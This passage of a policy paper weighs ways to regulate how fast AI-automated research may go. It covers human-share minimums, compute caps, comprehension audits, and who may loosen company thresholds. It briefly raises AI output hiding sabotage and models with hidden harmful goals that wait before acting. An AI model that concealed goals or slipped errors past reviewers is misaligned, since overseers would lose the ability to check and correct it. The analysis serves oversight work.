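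Measurement is also too imprecise for a strict limit. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An auditor could not tell from that estimate whether the company had exceeded a limit of two.

### Limiting the share of research without human review

Anthropic already publishes something close to this measure. AI leads 26% of its research and development and works at least as a collaborator on more than 90%, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In the work that AI leads, a person supervises and approves the results but doesn't have to understand them.

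A minimum human share would limit acceleration much as a leverage ratio limits borrowing. If people must do at least 20% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times as fast, just as a leverage ratio of 20% caps the leverage multiple at five. For this to work, the regulator has to weight each task by the time it would have taken without AI. If the regulator counted lines of code instead, the human share would shrink whenever AI wrote longer programs.

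The obvious way around the limit is to approve work without examining it. A manager could satisfy the rule by approving a hundred results in an afternoon. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions their AI systems may take without human approval, but warn that such lists may not match practice and that approval can be perfunctory.

How the regulator expresses the limit also matters. When automation rises from 90% to 99%, the automated share grows by only nine percentage points, but the possible speed-up rises from 10 to 100 times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly warn that automating one last bottleneck, such as choosing the direction of research, could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the metrics. Expressing the limit as the human share would make the rise from 90% to 99% much harder to overlook, because the human share would fall from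 10% to 1%.

A company that fell below the minimum could stop some automated work the same day, and this would not harm other companies the way a forced sale harms other investors. But if automated safety testing and security monitoring counted towards the total, the company might cut those first to protect its capabilities research.

### Limiting the computing power spent on automated research

Computing power is probably the easiest of the four to audit, because companies already track it closely to control costs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that would label each job as training, experiments, internal AI agents or service to customers. Companies would resist publishing these figures because they reveal strategy, and many stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing power they used for training. A regulator could receive the figures confidentially.

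A company could still disguise research agents as product testing or run them on a partner's machines. The more serious problem is that a fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold gain each year, so a company under a constant cap could run about nine times as much automated research after two years. If automation made algorithms improve faster, the cap would also loosen faster, just when it should be limiting research. The regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, but it would have to predict algorithmic progress to set that schedule.

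Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The delay would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, so generations could not keep getting shorter, though each could still bring a larger improvement than the last. The regulator would need only the company's internal records of when it began using each model, not a forecast of algorithmic progress.

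Companies can respond to a cap on computing power without much disruption. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A pause delays the company's work and costs it money, but unlike a forced sale of assets, it does not push other companies towards their limits.

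### Comparing research output with the capacity to check it

The last candidate is the closest to a leverage ratio. Research output can contain hidden mistakes or sabotage, much as a bank's assets can contain hidden losses, and people's capacity to find them works somewhat like equity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Neither amount has a natural unit, and nobody can say how many hours of checking a new training method requires.

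Bodkin and colleagues measured part of this gap in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors typically submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Because there was so much more code, the total number of comments may have stayed about the same or risen slightly. The drop in the rate could partly mean that the code needed fewer comments, and private projects at the leading companies may differ. Still, the drop fits what some researchers at those companies report, such as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

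The paper proposes to test people's understanding directly through comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible must explain it at short notice in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without AI analysing the work or answering for them. At least one of them must understand each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. If they fail, the company may not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until they understand what they had missed.

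The audits need not cover every project. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But finding a failure is easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 30%. The method is therefore better suited to stopping individual projects than to estimating the failure rate for the whole company.

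Comprehension audits would constrain a company during rapid growth, because output can double much faster than people's understanding. They are also harder to satisfy with a quick approval, and short notice makes cramming difficult. A first failure would stop only the affected work and give staff time to learn. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw systems already in use, which could do harm if one were a security fix or a tool hospitals relied on.

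The main weakness of the audits is that staff do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. A team could therefore understand its code and experiments perfectly and still miss a harmful goal inside the model. Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, such as how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but neither has said what value would trigger a limit.

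### Who can relax the limit

Companies can currently rewrite their own thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold as making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. By late April, it had replaced the 2018–2024 rate with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions. Anthropic described its first April revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained pace the company had seen without such contributions, and further acceleration had to seem likely rather than just be possible, as before.

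Each wording has reasonable arguments for it, but the July version is harder to cross than the April one. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's commitments have also become weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the current policy, Anthropic presents the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a fair objection to a limit a company sets for itself, and it supports having somebody else set a limit for all companies.

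OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and recommends the safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It tightened its security at the same time, so the rewrite may not loosen the rules. But a company has a strong interest in the result when it revises a rule that is just beginning to apply to it.

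The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that research automation was the only risk category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that had no outside evaluator.

A regulator that set the limit could later loosen it. American regulators cut the leverage requirement for the largest banks in 2025, but they first had to publish a proposal and take comments, and a dissenting governor explained his objections publicly. A law limiting AI research automation could require the same steps, and could fix the baseline so that nobody could loosen the limit by redefining normal progress.

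### The company or the model

Many AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on such thresholds, while the company's own Preparedness Framework does not. Regulating the model makes sense when the danger is what a customer could do with it. The speed of research depends more on the company: how many copies of a model it runs, which tools it gives them, how much computing power it has for experiments and who checks the results.

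A company could also divide its research among several models that each stay below a threshold, or rent models from its competitors. If it used agents from three suppliers, no supplier would see the total. The common threshold of Anterola and colleagues is worded in terms of a model, but its calculation compares successive models from one company.

A limit on the pace of research should therefore apply to the company, including its subsidiaries and any contractors that do research for it. The SEC's net capital rule covered only an investment bank's broker-dealer, which left the rest of the group free to hold risky assets. Rules for individual models would still be useful for suspending a system that has become dangerous.

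The regulator also has to decide which companies to cover. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that the strongest reporting and auditing rules apply to companies whose systems either lead the field in AI research ability or exceed a fixed level of it. The first criterion could exempt a company a few months behind the leaders, even if its systems were powerful enough to be dangerous. The second would cover more companies every year, and eventually anyone who could download a capable open model. Adding a minimum amount of computing power for research would spare universities and small firms, which could not run enough AI researchers to speed up the whole field.

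### Choosing a limit without knowing the danger point

Suppose a regulator decides to limit the pace of capability growth at each company to some multiple of the past trend. Above a certain pace, oversight and defences can no longer keep up, but nobody knows what that pace is. As with bank capital, the regulator can assign probabilities to the possibilities and compare expected costs. All the numbers here are invented. The regulator's probabilities for the highest safe pace are:

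- the trend itself, 5%
- 2 times the trend, 10%
- 3 times, 20%
- 5 times, 40%
- 10 times, 25%

Companies advance as fast as the limit allows. Each doubling of the pace brings benefits worth 10 units over the next ten years. Exceeding the safe pace does 10 units of damage a year. The damage totals 30 units if the regulator can undo it after three years, and 100 if it is irreversible and continues for the full ten.

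The last column adds threats from systems the limit does not reach, such as foreign or open models. The limit slows research on defences against these threats, which cause 30 units of harm if defensive research advances at the trend rate, 15 if it advances twice as fast, and so on.

| Limit, as a multiple of the trend | Chance that it is too high | Net benefit if damage is reversible | Net benefit if it is irreversible | Irreversible, and the limit slows defences |
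|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 2 | 5% | 8.5 | **5** | −10 |
| 3 | 15% | 11.5 | 1 | **−9** |
| 5 | 35% | **12.5** | −12 | −18 |
| 10 | 75% | 10.5 | −42 | −45 |

If the damage is reversible, the best limit is five times the trend, the same as the common threshold. If it is irreversible, the best limit falls to twice the trend, even though there is an 85% chance that a faster pace would have been safe. If the damage lasted thirty years and amounted to 300 units, the best limit would allow no acceleration.

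Reversibility also affects how much the regulator can learn. A regulator that can undo mistakes can raise the limit gradually and lower it again at the first sign of trouble, but that sign may come too late if the damage is irreversible. Even a few years without incident at three times the trend would not prove that pace safe, because a model with a hidden harmful goal might not act on it until later.

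When the limit also slows defences, the best limit rises from two to three. Exempting defensive research would restore the results in the previous column and allow a limit of two, with a net benefit of 5 instead of −9. But companies would have a reason to label capabilities research as defence, and much of the work is hard to classify, since a system that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. The exemption is worth having only if auditors can check what the research is for.

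The regulator must also leave room for measurement error. If METR's interval is typical, the true pace could be almost 1.5 times the central estimate. To be reasonably sure that the true pace stays below twice the trend, the regulator would have to act when the estimate reached about 1.4 times the trend.
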